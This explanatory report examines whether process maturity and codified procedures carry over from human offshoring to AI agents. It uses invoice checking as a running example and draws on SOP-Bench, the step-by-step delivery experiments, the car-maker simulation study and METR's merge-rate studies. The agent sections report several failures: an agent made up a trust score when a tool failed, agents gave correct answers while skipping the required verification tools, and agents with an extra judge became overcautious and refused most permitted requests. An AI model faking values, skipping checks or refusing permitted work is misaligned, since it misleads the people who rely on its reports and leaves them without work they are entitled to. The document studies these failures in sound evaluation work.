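Ramasubbu and Balan also tested the firms' standard formulas for estimating effort on the 34 projects and found an average error of more than 50%. The formulas could not handle new scripting languages or projects that joined business systems from different vendors. Two firms with the highest rating and long records of past work still had trouble predicting the effort for unfamiliar work.

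*Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance* (Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues, 2008) examined 42 projects at one level 5 firm. Splitting work between locations made the projects harder to coordinate. Investment in structured processes reduced the harm, apparently through learning activities built on those processes. A company that copied the procedures but left out the learning might therefore gain much less.

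### Which firms end up in the data

El Emam and Briand (1997) reviewed the early evidence on software process improvement and found no study that established cause and effect. A company might have improved anyway because its staff gained experience or because it bought better tools. All the case studies they cited were success stories, and nobody knew how many failures had gone unpublished.

Failures are hard to study even when companies are willing to talk about them. Organisations at lower maturity levels were less likely to record defects, so they often had no figures to compare. El Emam and Briand cite a survey of 300 measurement programmes started since 1980, of which fewer than 75 counted as successful in 1990. A company whose improvement effort collapsed may well have stopped measuring too.

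Firms also choose whether to seek a rating. One with capable managers, patient clients and money to spare is more likely to pay for an appraisal, and also more likely to deliver good software without one. Agrawal and Chari's four firms were a convenience sample, as the researchers acknowledge, from a worldwide population of 141 at level 5. Their main contacts worked in the firms' process departments, which had an interest in showing that process worked. The researchers checked the data for inconsistencies, and one firm compared employees' reported hours with its records of when they swiped in and out, but the figures still came from the firms. The SEI's survey of level 4 and 5 organisations also relied on participants' own accounts of how they had done. *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop* (Paulk and Chrissis, 2002) gives preliminary results based on 41 replies from 132 organisations.

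The twenty-year study of defect severity avoids some of these problems because it follows one firm through several maturity levels and the firm's customer audited the data. The programming language stayed the same throughout, and neither team experience nor staff turnover had a significant effect. The study cannot show whether another company would have gained as much from the same practices.

Even if higher maturity does improve results, a single rating doesn't tell a client which practices are responsible, and most of them may have contributed nothing. El Emam and Briand describe a study that divided the maturity of computing departments into four parts: standardisation, project management, tools and organisation. A higher combined score was associated with better service in working out what users needed, but when the four scores were taken separately, this was true only of organisation.

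### Results that start after the requirements

Agrawal and Chari began counting effort and time once the requirements were in place. Suppose the manufacturer commissions a program to check its invoices, and nobody mentions credit notes. The provider builds what the document describes, finishes on the predicted day and leaves few defects. The project is excellent by the study's measures, but the manufacturer will keep paying some invoices in full when credit notes should have reduced them. A provider that spent three months interviewing the clerks would score the same as one that copied an old requirements document, if the programming went equally well.

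Defect counts could catch some of these omissions, since customers complain when software doesn't do what they need, but whether a complaint counts as a defect depends on the contract. In the data on severity, the firm and its customer reviewed each report after delivery to make sure it wasn't a request for a new feature. That rule is sensible for deciding who pays, but it means a need that nobody wrote down can easily be classed as a new feature and left out of the quality figures. *The role of software processes and communication in offshore software development*, which used data from projects in India, measured effort, elapsed time and rework. Of these, rework is the most likely to reveal a misunderstood requirement, but only if someone noticed the mistake and corrected it within the project.

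The study of computing departments is more directly relevant to the question because its researchers also measured the quality of the requirements. None of the four parts of maturity was significantly related to that quality. The researchers used their own questionnaire rather than the CMM, so this is weak evidence against the frameworks. Still, based on the outcome studies, a client has more reason to expect that a mature provider will build what the specification describes than that the specification will describe what the client needs. The same limit would apply to a rated company that runs AI agents.

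### Stable processes and changing agents

If mature firms did reduce variance, they did it by having people work in much the same way long enough for past results to be a guide to future ones. But an operator can change how an agent works in an afternoon by installing a new model version, rewording a prompt or adding a tool.

Suppose an agent has made about three wrong approvals per thousand invoices for six months, and the operator then switches to a newer model. The new model may be better on average and still misread a currency code that the old one handled correctly. The six months of error figures come from the old model. If the operator rechecks 200 approvals a month, it would expect to find 0.6 errors a month at the old rate and 1.2 if the rate had doubled, so it could take many months to notice the difference, and the model may have changed again by then.

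The 34 agile projects are the nearest human parallel. The firms' archives were little help in estimating them because the technology had changed, and an agent's operator may face a smaller version of this problem at every update. Unlike those firms, the operator can keep the old version in service while running thousands of past invoices through the new one, and compare the decisions before switching. A provider couldn't ask its clerks to do that each time someone joined the team. The comparison won't show, though, how the new version handles kinds of invoices that aren't among the old ones.

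Low variance may also be less reassuring in an agent than in a team of clerks. Ten clerks make partly different mistakes, so one clerk's misunderstanding affects only some of the invoices. An agent that handles all 10,000 may apply the same misunderstanding to every invoice of a certain type. Its monthly error rate could look steady until a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and then hundreds of approvals could go wrong at once. An operator would need to know the agent's error rate for each type of invoice as well as its overall rate.

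In the offshore projects, learning made process spending effective. With agents, that learning depends on the operator recording each correction where the agent will use it. This is a reason to think maturity could matter at least as much with agents as with people.

The studies of human teams can't show whether higher process maturity improves the results of agent work, since none of them involved agents. Ratings under CMMI AIM are still too new to provide evidence. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give organisations at different maturity levels the same model and the same tasks, then count errors against correct answers established independently. Without those controls, a mature company might do better only because it could afford a stronger model.

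## Written procedures as instructions for agents

### Codifying a process

The maturity frameworks require written procedures, but each organisation has to write its own. Codification means turning a way of working into instructions that someone else can follow. The instructions for the manufacturer's invoices need at least five elements.

| Element | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
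| Steps | What does the worker do, and in what order? | Open the invoice, call up the order, compare the two |
| Inputs | What does each step need? | The order number, the delivery record |
| Decision rules | What follows from each finding? | If the quantities differ, do not approve |
| Thresholds | How large a difference matters? | More than 1% on a unit price |
| Exceptions | When does the rule not apply? | One supplier bills freight on a separate line |

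Most clerks can easily list the steps. Thresholds and exceptions take longer to list because experienced clerks apply them without thinking, and some are left out of the document.

In *Getting Offshoring Right*, a 2005 Harvard Business Review article, Ravi Aron and Jitendra Singh argued that companies should work out which processes are suitable to send abroad before choosing a country and a vendor and bargaining over the price, which is where many companies began. One of their main tests was codifiability, meaning how fully the people who do a job can describe what to do in each situation. If the manufacturer's clerks can do this for nearly every invoice, a team on another continent can take over with little risk. If they keep answering "it depends", mistakes are likely and the work should stay closer to home.

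How fully work can be codified also depends on who will read the instructions. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient registration procedure from the University of North Texas Health Science Center, which mentions verifying insurance in two separate steps but doesn't explain how to do it or why it comes up twice. Staff who know the field can probably work this out, but the paper's experiments suggest that agents find such instructions ambiguous. The paper describes this problem as common in business procedures.

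### A vague line and an executable one

The manufacturer's old procedure might contain this line:

> Check that the invoice matches the purchase order.

An agent may decide for itself what counts as a match, and perhaps decide differently on the next invoice. A version that leaves less room for interpretation could read:

> The agent MUST call `get_purchase_order` with the order number on the invoice and compare the quantity and unit price on every line. If any quantity differs, or any unit price differs by more than 1%, the agent MUST NOT approve the invoice and MUST send it to a person. If the supplier is on the separate-freight list, the agent MUST leave the freight line out of this comparison and check it against the agreed rate. If a price differs by 1% or less, the agent SHOULD record both prices. It MAY add a comment for the buyer.

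The capitalised words come from RFC 2119, a 1997 standard for writing internet specifications. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that the reader can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks something optional.

The new version is more than ten times as long, mostly because it contains decisions that the old one left out. Someone at the manufacturer had to choose the 1% tolerance and decide to allow none for quantities. The new version still has gaps, such as how to handle an invoice without an order number.

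### SOP-Bench

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), mostly at Amazon, built SOP-Bench to test how well agents carry out business procedures. Its first version had about 1,800 tasks across ten procedures, for jobs such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and verifying businesses. For each task, the agent receives the procedure, the details of one case and a set of tools, such as one that validates an insurance policy. The tools are mock-ups that return prepared answers, so every agent works with the same data. The agent succeeds if its final answer matches the expected one.

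To build a procedure, a person supplies a business task and the steps it requires. A language model then drafts a schema that lists the inputs and their allowed values. Without a schema, a procedure might tell the agent to calculate a patient's smoking risk by its "preferred methodology". The schema requires the agent to base the risk on one of three values (never, former or current). The model then works on the procedure's text and generates the cases and tools, and people check the output of each stage. The team also deliberately adds complications, including redundant tools, irrelevant details and ambiguous rules.

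It is unclear who wrote the procedures. A disclaimer in the 2025 paper states that language models generated them, but according to the 2026 version, human experts wrote the first drafts and a model refined them. The ten original topics have the same number of tasks in both versions. If a model did most of the writing, the procedures may be tidier than those in a real office, despite the added complications.

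The researchers tested two agent designs, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. The function-calling agent calls tools in a loop until it has an answer. The ReAct agent also writes down its reasoning before each call and considers the result before the next. The function-calling agent completed 27% of the tasks correctly, and the ReAct agent completed 48%. The 48% figure may be wrong, because the results printed for the ten procedures average about 41%, and two of the rows are identical, which suggests a copying error.

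When the tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, an agent made up a value between 0 and 100 and carried on. In video classification, where each task needed five of the 25 available tools, the function-calling agent used at least one wrong tool every time. Human experts' ratings of how simple the procedures were correlated only weakly with the agents' success for both designs, although ten procedures are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. On this evidence, a manager who picks work for an agent by how easy it looks to a person could pick tasks that the agent often fails.

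These scores are out of date. The 2026 version has 2,411 tasks, and its best combination of model and agent design, Claude 4 Opus with ReAct, averaged 72%. The best agents completed every patient registration task, while both original agents had failed all of them. No combination reached 60% on business verification. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 63% with the same design.

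Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the model behind the original scores, reached about 65% with both designs in the 2026 version, so the agents or the procedures, tools and cases must also have changed. Changing the tools alone can affect scores. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a video annotation task rose from 21% to 37% when the researchers removed 20 irrelevant tools and left the six useful ones.

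*GenericAgent* (2026) reports even higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 100% with two agent programs and 85% with a third. The test was probably small. All the scores are multiples of five, and if the roughly two million tokens (pieces of text) reported for each program cover the whole test, they were too few to read the procedures for all 2,411 tasks once.

Agents can also score highly on SOP-Bench despite making mistakes, because its scorer does not check the information that agents pass to their tools. *MENTOR* (2026) examined patient registration, in which the agent looks up details such as insurance status and then enters them in a final call. In 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful, and 48% of the Llama 3.1 runs, the details the agent entered did not match what it had looked up.

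In SOP-Bench, the agent always receives the right procedure. At a company with hundreds of procedures, the agent would also need to find the one that applies. Most research on agents and procedures has left this problem open, according to *SOPRAG* (2026).

### SOP-Maze and long procedures

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *SOP-Maze* from procedures used in actual work. They started with 300,000 records of how departments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, had used language models. From these they chose 23 common types of work, such as taking restaurant reservations and analysing complaints, and built 397 tasks. The average task description was about 5,000 tokens long, several times the length of a typical SOP-Bench procedure. The models had to choose the correct response but didn't use tools, so *SOP-Maze* tests reading and deciding more than it tests agents at work.

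The best of 18 models scored 46 out of 100. This overstates its accuracy, because a wrong answer in the right format earned a fifth of a point. The model got only 132 tasks, about a third, fully right. But the researchers deliberately chose cases that had caused trouble for Meituan's staff, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score is weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail on ordinary work. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have since divided the tasks into 3,422 subtasks and still report that nearly all leading models struggle.

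The errors fell into three groups. In "route blindness", a model took the wrong branch or skipped a step because it wrongly treated the conditions for the next step as met. In the second group, models misread conversations. For example, one customer threatened to complain and later dropped the matter, but models still recorded a complaint. The third group was arithmetic errors, such as miscalculating how long a customer had waited for a reply.

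To find the causes, the researchers took one scenario for each kind of error and simplified it in stages. In the scenario on reply times, two of the three best models were right only 30% and 40% of the time with the full task, but all three reached 90% when asked the question directly. They could do the calculation but often failed when it was part of a long procedure. Route blindness also fell sharply once the models had only one constraint to apply. But accuracy on sarcasm levelled off at around 70% however much the researchers simplified the instructions, so rewriting the procedure would not have helped much.

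An operator could respond to the first two problems by giving the agent less of the procedure at a time. First, though, it helps to know how much improving the wording alone can achieve.

### The gain from precise wording

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures in the style of the invoice example and compared four ways of giving them to one model, DeepSeek V3.2. They counted correct answers and also checked whether the agent had followed the procedure. A correct answer is ungrounded if the agent reached it without following the procedure. In this study, the agent counted as having followed the procedure if it called at least half the tools the task was expected to need.

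| What the agent received | Correct answers | Correct answers with the procedure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original procedure plus a description of the tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The full rewrite raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 83%. In early experiments, inserting formal words like MUST and SHOULD into the existing text brought negligible improvement, and describing the tools in an appendix added less than one percentage point. The large gain came only when the procedure also specified the tool and inputs for each step, the thresholds, and the unusual cases.

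Some of the 22 points may come from correcting errors. While developing the new procedures, Schabert and Peters found and fixed errors in four domains, using pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. The new procedures may therefore suit these tasks better than others.

The rewrite also increased ungrounded answers from 0.3% to 5.1% of all correct answers. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the detail in the new text, which lets the model infer the answer without calling the tools. For example, an agent that knows the 1% threshold might approve an invoice with an ordinary-looking price without opening the order.

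### One step at a time

In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters gave four models the same rewritten procedures in two ways. In the first, the agent had the whole procedure in its instructions from the start, as is usual. In the second, a separate program released one step, waited for the agent to report what it had done, and then released the next. The agent could not see later steps or choose their order.

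The experiment had 15,475 trials across 13 of SOP-Bench's business domains. The four models ranged from the small, cheap Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four. All had open weights, and none was among the strongest models of 2026. The table gives results for 12 domains, because the measure of adherence didn't work for video annotation. In each cell, the first figure is for the whole procedure and the second for one step at a time.

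| Model | Process adherence | Correct with the procedure followed | Change in all correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

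All four models followed the procedure more often when they received it in separate steps. The smallest model improved most. It often failed to work out what to do next when given the whole text, but each separate step specified one action with one tool.

Most of the small model's 6.5-point gain came from answers that would have been correct anyway but were now backed by the procedure. Its total of correct answers rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers in total. For DeepSeek and Kimi, the share of answers that were both correct and backed by the procedure didn't change significantly.

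Showing agents only the current step of a procedure, instead of the whole text, had very different effects across domains. In detecting falsified web traffic, the share of correct answers backed by the procedure rose by an average of 40 percentage points, because agents with the whole text had often not followed it. In video classification, that share fell by 22 points. The video procedure has many branches, and an agent that sees only the current step cannot look ahead to see where a branch leads.

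Releasing the steps separately also made the work more predictable, though less so for the small model, Ministral. Given the whole procedure at once, Ministral used an average of 20 different sequences of tools per domain, and 44 on one procedure, so a supervisor could hardly have known what to expect. For classifying dangerous goods, GLM went from six sequences to one, but Ministral used more than before, even though it skipped fewer steps.

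### Correct answers without the work

Ungrounded answers were uncommon overall. They made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model, when agents had the whole procedure, and about 0.3% with separate steps. But they were concentrated in the "know your business" domain, where the agent has to verify a company before accepting it as a customer. In that domain, 31% to 49% of the correct answers were ungrounded when agents had the whole procedure. The figure for the most capable model was 48%.

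If 97 of every 100 invoices deserve approval, an agent that approves all of them unread will be right 97% of the time. The manufacturer pays for checks to catch the other three. A client that judges only the final decisions may not notice that the agent is skipping those checks until someone sends a forged invoice. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that evaluations of agents still focus largely on outcomes.

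When Schabert and Peters released the steps one by one, ungrounded answers almost disappeared from "know your business", but the effect on correct answers differed between models. Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54 out of 90, while the number backed by the procedure rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35. All 35 were backed by the procedure, compared with 37 of the 73 before, so DeepSeek lost the 36 answers it had reached by luck or shortcuts without increasing the number backed by the procedure.

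Schabert and Peters consider a loss of this kind "the point rather than a caveat", since the remaining answers are backed by a record. That view is reasonable for a bank that must show a regulator how it checked each customer. It is less convincing for the manufacturer, which also wants to pay the right invoices. If following a procedure carefully gives the right result less often than taking a shortcut, the operator needs to find out why. The procedure or a tool might be faulty, the agent might be bad at following the procedure, or the test cases might contain clues that real cases lack.

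### What counted as following the procedure

The measure of process adherence is lenient. An agent that called three of six expected tools passed, even if it called them in the wrong order, entered the wrong data or ignored the results. The scores of 95% to 99% therefore don't mean that agents carried out the procedure completely. An agent that made the mismatched patient registrations in *MENTOR* would also have passed if it had made enough of the right calls.

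The leniency also affects the headline claim about ungrounded answers. According to the paper's introduction, the agents in "know your business" used none of the verification tools. But the measure counts a correct answer as ungrounded if the agent called fewer than half of them, so some of these agents may have done part of the checking.

When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the result reversed for two models: with one step delivered at a time, adherence fell from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The improvement for the more capable models therefore depends on how strictly adherence is defined. The reversal isn't conclusive either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs. Schabert and Peters tried inferring the list from successful runs, but a list based on one delivery method made the other look worse. The reduction in ungrounded answers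 held for the small model under every definition they tried.

The experiment also doesn't show which feature of step-by-step delivery improved the results. Agents given one step at a time received shorter instructions, could not look ahead, and got some extra guidance with each step, such as being told to treat an empty result from a tool as a success. If the shorter instructions accounted for most of the improvement, an operator could divide up the procedure and still let the agent read all of it. Unlike real tools, the mock tools never timed out or changed, and each model tried each task only once per method.

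### When the procedure is wrong

Enforced steps protect the manufacturer from an agent that skips the delivery record, but they also make the agent repeat any mistakes in the procedure. In a customer service pilot, agents that received the steps separately scored 14 points below those that received the whole text. The procedure placed the check for whether a case needed escalating before the check for whether someone had already resolved it. Agents that could read the whole text were better able to work around the bad order.

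The step-by-step records also made this mistake easy to find. Schabert and Peters gave them to another AI agent, which corrected the order of the two tests within a minute. The gap then shrank to four points. With only the final answers, someone would have had to read hundreds of conversations to find the mistake.

Warehouse inspection, a domain the researchers excluded, is harder to judge. The barcode-checking tool contradicted the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. Agents that used the tool as instructed were right 45% of the time. Agents given the whole procedure were right 57% of the time, because they took the barcode result from the case data instead of relying on the tool. Nothing suggests that they had noticed a fault in the tool, and their score would have been the same whether they had noticed one or were simply skipping work.

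Research on human workers describes a similar conflict. Schabert and Peters cite a 2005 article by de Treville, Antonakis and Edelson, *Can standard operating procedures be motivating?*, to support the view that strict checklists make people more consistent but less able to catch errors in the checklist. The parallel is limited because a clerk can usually read the whole checklist, compare notes with colleagues and tell a supervisor that a step makes no sense, while an agent that sees one step at a time can do these things only if the operator has provided a way. Well-run firms also let people depart from the rules openly. At the level 5 software firms, for example, 34 teams got permission to use agile methods while the process groups monitored them.

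An operator could imitate that arrangement by adding an option to every step for the agent to stop if the instruction doesn't fit the case, explain why and pass the invoice to the person responsible for the procedure. This would let people correct the procedure without letting the agent improvise. It would only help if the agent recognised bad instructions, which the experiment didn't measure.

Another option is to enforce the prohibitions and let the agent decide how to do the task. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested this on SOPBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, in which the agent must carry out permitted customer requests and refuse forbidden ones. Agents with the procedure in their instructions refused 94% of the forbidden requests but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. When a second language model judged each action, the agents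 became so cautious that they completed only 24% of the permitted requests. In the banking tasks, a checker that blocked only actions that broke a formal rule stopped every forbidden request, and the agent completed 70% of the permitted ones, compared with 58% with the written procedure alone. The manufacturer could use such a rule to forbid approval until the agent has opened the delivery record.

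For the invoices, the extra cost of separate steps would hardly matter. At the prices in Schabert and Peters's study, 10,000 tasks a month with Kimi would cost about $440 instead of $210. The loss of accuracy could matter much more, since a drop of 3.8 points would mean 380 more wrong answers. However, error rates on the benchmark may not predict those on invoices well. Separate steps suit work that always follows the same sequence, such as comparing the invoice with the order and then with the delivery record. They are less suited to investigating a mismatch, because what the agent should look at next depends on what it has just found.

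The most codifiable part of the job may not need an agent. A procedure that names every tool, threshold and exception is close to being a computer program, and ordinary software can compare two prices more cheaply than an agent and without ever skipping the check. Under Aron and Singh's test, work that people can describe completely was the safest to send to clerks abroad, but the manufacturer might now give it to ordinary software and keep the agent for reading a supplier's explanation of why the quantities differ.

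## Requirements that written specifications left out

In the experiments with rewritten procedures, agents did much better after someone added the missing tools, thresholds and exceptions. But people writing a procedure can add only what they notice is missing. Leonardi and Bailey describe in detail how hard it is to notice. They watched engineers at a car maker send work to colleagues in India who had the same kind of degree and used the same software.

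### Simulation work at a car maker

The company, which Leonardi and Bailey call International Automobile Corporation, opened a centre in India in 2003. The centre had no vehicles of its own and worked only on tasks from the company's other engineering centres. Many of these tasks came from performance engineers in Mexico and the United States, who test vehicles by simulation. They build a computer model of a car from the design drawings of its parts and calculate, for example, what happens to it in a crash.

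The work seemed ideal for offshoring because it was digital. One manager compared it to sending a bumper abroad for testing, except that "the postage is free". Managers in the United States thought the receiving engineers needed to know how to use the software and interpret models made with it. They expected anyone with an engineering degree and good software skills to know both. The Indian engineers had the degrees and the skills, so the managers concluded that a brief request form with the details of each assignment would be enough.

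Leonardi and Bailey spent 10.5 months observing 29 engineers and three coordinators at the three sites, and interviewed managers. They surveyed everyone in Mexico and the United States who had sent work to India, and 118 of the 122 replied. A manager at each of the two sending sites had also kept a task log, and these logs provided data on 163 tasks over two years.

Mexican engineers dealt directly with their Indian counterparts. In the United States, an engineer described the task briefly to one of the three coordinators, who wrote the full instructions, sent them to India and reviewed the work that came back.

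### What the receiving engineers could not read

A simulation model divides the surfaces of a car into a mesh of small shapes. Smaller shapes give more precise results but take longer to compute. If the mesh is fine at the front and coarse elsewhere, an experienced engineer can tell that the model's maker wanted to study the front. This purpose isn't recorded in the file, and the software had no place for notes.

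The Indian engineers could build a mesh, but they often couldn't tell why a colleague had built one in a particular way. The engineers who sent them work had to explain which kind of model an analysis needed, what an existing model was for, and what to change if a certain error occurred.

In one case, a US coordinator opened a model for a frontal crash test and found a five-millimetre mesh on the rear door. The test needed that much detail only at the front of the car. With a fine mesh everywhere, the simulation would have taken far too long, and the coordinator expected to spend three or four hours correcting the model. The coordinator had thought the instructions were clear. The software's error checks couldn't catch this kind of mistake, because the model was technically sound but unsuitable for this analysis.

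Another Indian engineer modelled half of a truck's fuel system and used the software's mirror function to create the other half, which put a fuel door on each side of the truck. Most of the Indian engineers had grown up in families without a car, and many had never driven one. The sender probably would not have thought to specify the number of fuel doors.

### The five practices that replaced the form

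The senders gradually developed five practices to make up for what the request form left out.

| Practice | What it involved | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements | Spelling out the analysis, the model and the likely problems | Mexican engineers and US coordinators |
| Monitoring progress | Calling or emailing to ask about the work and stress the deadline | Mexican engineers and US coordinators |
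| Fixing returns | Inspecting finished models and correcting them | Mexican engineers and US coordinators |
| Routing tasks strategically | Finding out how busy the Indian centre was and timing new tasks accordingly | US coordinators only |
| Filtering quality | Comparing results with the requirements and sending faulty work back | US coordinators only |

One Mexican engineer began with the standard form, but the jobs kept coming back with problems. Emails and phone calls helped a little. Slides with pictures of earlier models and arrows pointing to the important features worked best. They took a long time to make, partly because the engineer had to anticipate every problem that might come up, whereas someone doing the job personally has to deal only with the problems that arise.

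Because the coordinators filtered the models, US engineers rarely saw a faulty one, and one engineer called offshoring "pretty easy". The engineers' managers were largely unaware of how much the coordinators did and wanted to abolish the role. A brief description seemed enough to them, since that was all their engineers had to supply.

### Rework and ratings

According to the logs, the sending engineers spent an average of 4.5 hours per task explaining the work and checking its progress, and another 5.5 hours redoing it. Rework varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.9 hours. The engineers had expected the tasks to take about 77 hours on average. The logs understate the effort because they leave out the hours that the US coordinators spent on instructions and repairs. The engineers rated the Indian centre's performance at 3.58 out of 5.

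Mexican engineers spent significantly more time than US engineers on communication and rework, and they gave significantly lower ratings. In the logs, the hours spent on a task and any delay together accounted for 39% of the variation in its rating. The US engineers' higher ratings don't show that their arrangement produced better models in India, because a coordinator had already checked and often corrected the work they rated, and their ratings partly reflect how little trouble it had caused them.

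The Indian engineers preferred the Mexican arrangement. They could see what the sender had done in an old model but had to guess why. A Mexican engineer could tell them, while a coordinator often didn't know the specialty well enough to answer and had to pass the question on. The Indian engineers also wanted larger and more complex work, and tasks from Mexico were expected to take 126 hours, compared with 50 for those from the United States.

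### Five kinds of missing requirement

The car maker's problems and the manufacturer's invoices suggest five kinds of requirement that specifications tend to leave out.

| Kind | At the car maker | In invoice checking | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trade knowledge | Use a fine mesh only where the analysis needs detail | A credit note reduces the amount owed | Yes, but there is a lot of it |
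| Knowledge of the firm and its products | A truck has one fuel door | The company is in dispute with a certain supplier | Mostly, but it goes out of date |
| Purpose of the task | The model is for a frontal crash test | The check is there to catch forged invoices | Yes, often in a sentence |
| Unstated standards of quality | The simulation should finish in a reasonable time | A query to a supplier should be clear enough to act on | In part |
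| Exceptions | What to change if a certain error occurs | One supplier bills freight on a separate line | Only those that someone foresees |

Most of the knowledge missing from the car maker's instructions was implicit rather than tacit, so it could be put into words, but there was an enormous amount of it. Leonardi and Bailey compare this to what AI researchers call the common-sense problem, the difficulty of explaining every basic step of a practice to a person or machine with no experience of it. They also noticed that detailed instructions from Mexico looked just like those from the United States, which suggests that the senders were mostly writing down knowledge common to their trade and only occasionally their own office's habits.

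The purpose of a task is usually the easiest of the five to add. A rule about the mesh on the rear door helps with one model, but an engineer who knows that the model is for a frontal crash can work out that rule and several others, provided they have the trade knowledge. In the mesh case, Leonardi and Bailey could not tell whether the Indian engineer was unaware of the type of test or didn't know what such a test requires. Stating the purpose would have solved the problem only if the engineer was unaware of the type of test.

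Standards of quality are harder to write down. An expert can set a limit on running time and supply examples of good work, but may still reject a model for reasons they struggle to explain. Knowledge of a firm can also be hard to separate from the place where people use it. Nicholson and Sahay (2004) describe problems with such embedded knowledge at a British software company and its Indian subsidiary, so owning the provider does not remove them.

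Nobody can list the exceptions that nobody has foreseen. For those, the most a document can do is tell the reader whom to ask.

### Recording who knows

At the Indian company TATA Consultancy Services (TCS), documents did this systematically. *Coordinating Expertise Across Knowledge Boundaries in Offshore-Outsourcing Projects* (Kotlarsky, Scarbrough and Oshri, 2014) examines how TCS took over software from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, based on interviews with 52 people between 2006 and 2008. TCS was one of five vendors in a €1.8 billion contract that the bank announced in 2005, and it had three months to learn to support hundreds of programs.

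TCS staff in Amsterdam read the bank's documents and questioned its experts. They then filled in standard templates describing each program's business purpose, how it worked and how it linked to other programs, and the bank's experts corrected them. A colleague in Mumbai compared the corrected templates with the program's source code and sent back questions. The colleague then explained the program to the bank's expert by video conference, and the bank tested the two TCS engineers by giving them problems to solve.

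The engineers didn't try to record everything the bank's experts knew, and they sometimes added things the bank had not mentioned. One engineer, who had worked on a similar system that failed to check whether new accounts had a date of birth, put a warning about this in the bank's documentation. Writing a specification can therefore draw out the provider's knowledge as well as the client's.

The documents were worst for programs that had run for years without trouble. Nobody had updated these documents, and the bank's expert remembered little about the programs. For one such program, the engineer in Mumbai had to reconstruct the documentation from the source code, which did not fully show the program's business purpose or its links to other programs. When a real failure occurred, the two engineers responsible for the program could not find the cause. But their documents identified the technology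 the program used, and they searched the company's directory for a specialist, who helped them fix the problem.

TCS attached names, roles and contact details to the documents and recorded who had made each change to the code, a practice Kotlarsky and colleagues call "codification of the knower". The expert's tacit knowledge stayed unwritten, but others could find the expert when the documents lacked what they needed. The study covers a single project, and only three of the people interviewed worked for the bank. It is hard to say how much the records contributed without a comparable project that lacked them.

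The manufacturer could easily do the same. Next to the rule about the separate freight line, it could record who introduced the rule, when and why. An agent that came across an unfamiliar kind of freight charge could then send the invoice to that person. This works only while the person is still there, and a company that replaces its clerks with an agent may eventually have nobody to name.

### Agents' work that passes the tests

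AI agents start from a different position than the Indian engineers did. Language models learn from text that includes textbooks and code, so general trade knowledge is probably their smallest gap. They know little about a particular firm unless they have access to its records. Their work will therefore probably function but often not suit the firm that asked for it.

Programming offers a way to check this. A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits the change as a pull request. Automatic tests show whether the code works, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the change into the project.

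METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, according to METR's *Research Update* (2025). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four included too few tests of their own. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and only one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for a whole task.

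The reviewers in that study were not the projects' own maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by contrast, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents based on five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and all but 31 of the pull requests had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written the code.

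The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted the agents' results so that an approval rate of 68% counted as 100%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some had wordy code or ignored the project's standards, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem. Unstated standards therefore explain only some of the rejections, since the tests also missed ordinary errors.

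If maintainers accept only 68% of the changes that their own projects once accepted, their standards probably differ from person to person or shift over time, and no written specification could state such standards exactly.

The study probably understates how well agents would do in practice. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its main improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

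### Results from newer models and ordinary companies

Maintainers can write down some of their standards if they have enough time. For the benchmark FrontierCode, released in June 2026 by the AI company Cognition, more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote down what would make a change acceptable. They spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Hyrax (2026). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks and 34.3% and 51.8% on two broader sets, as The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports. A client would not spend 40 hours describing a job that takes an afternoon, but it might spend that long on criteria for processing invoices, since the same criteria would apply to 10,000 of them a month.

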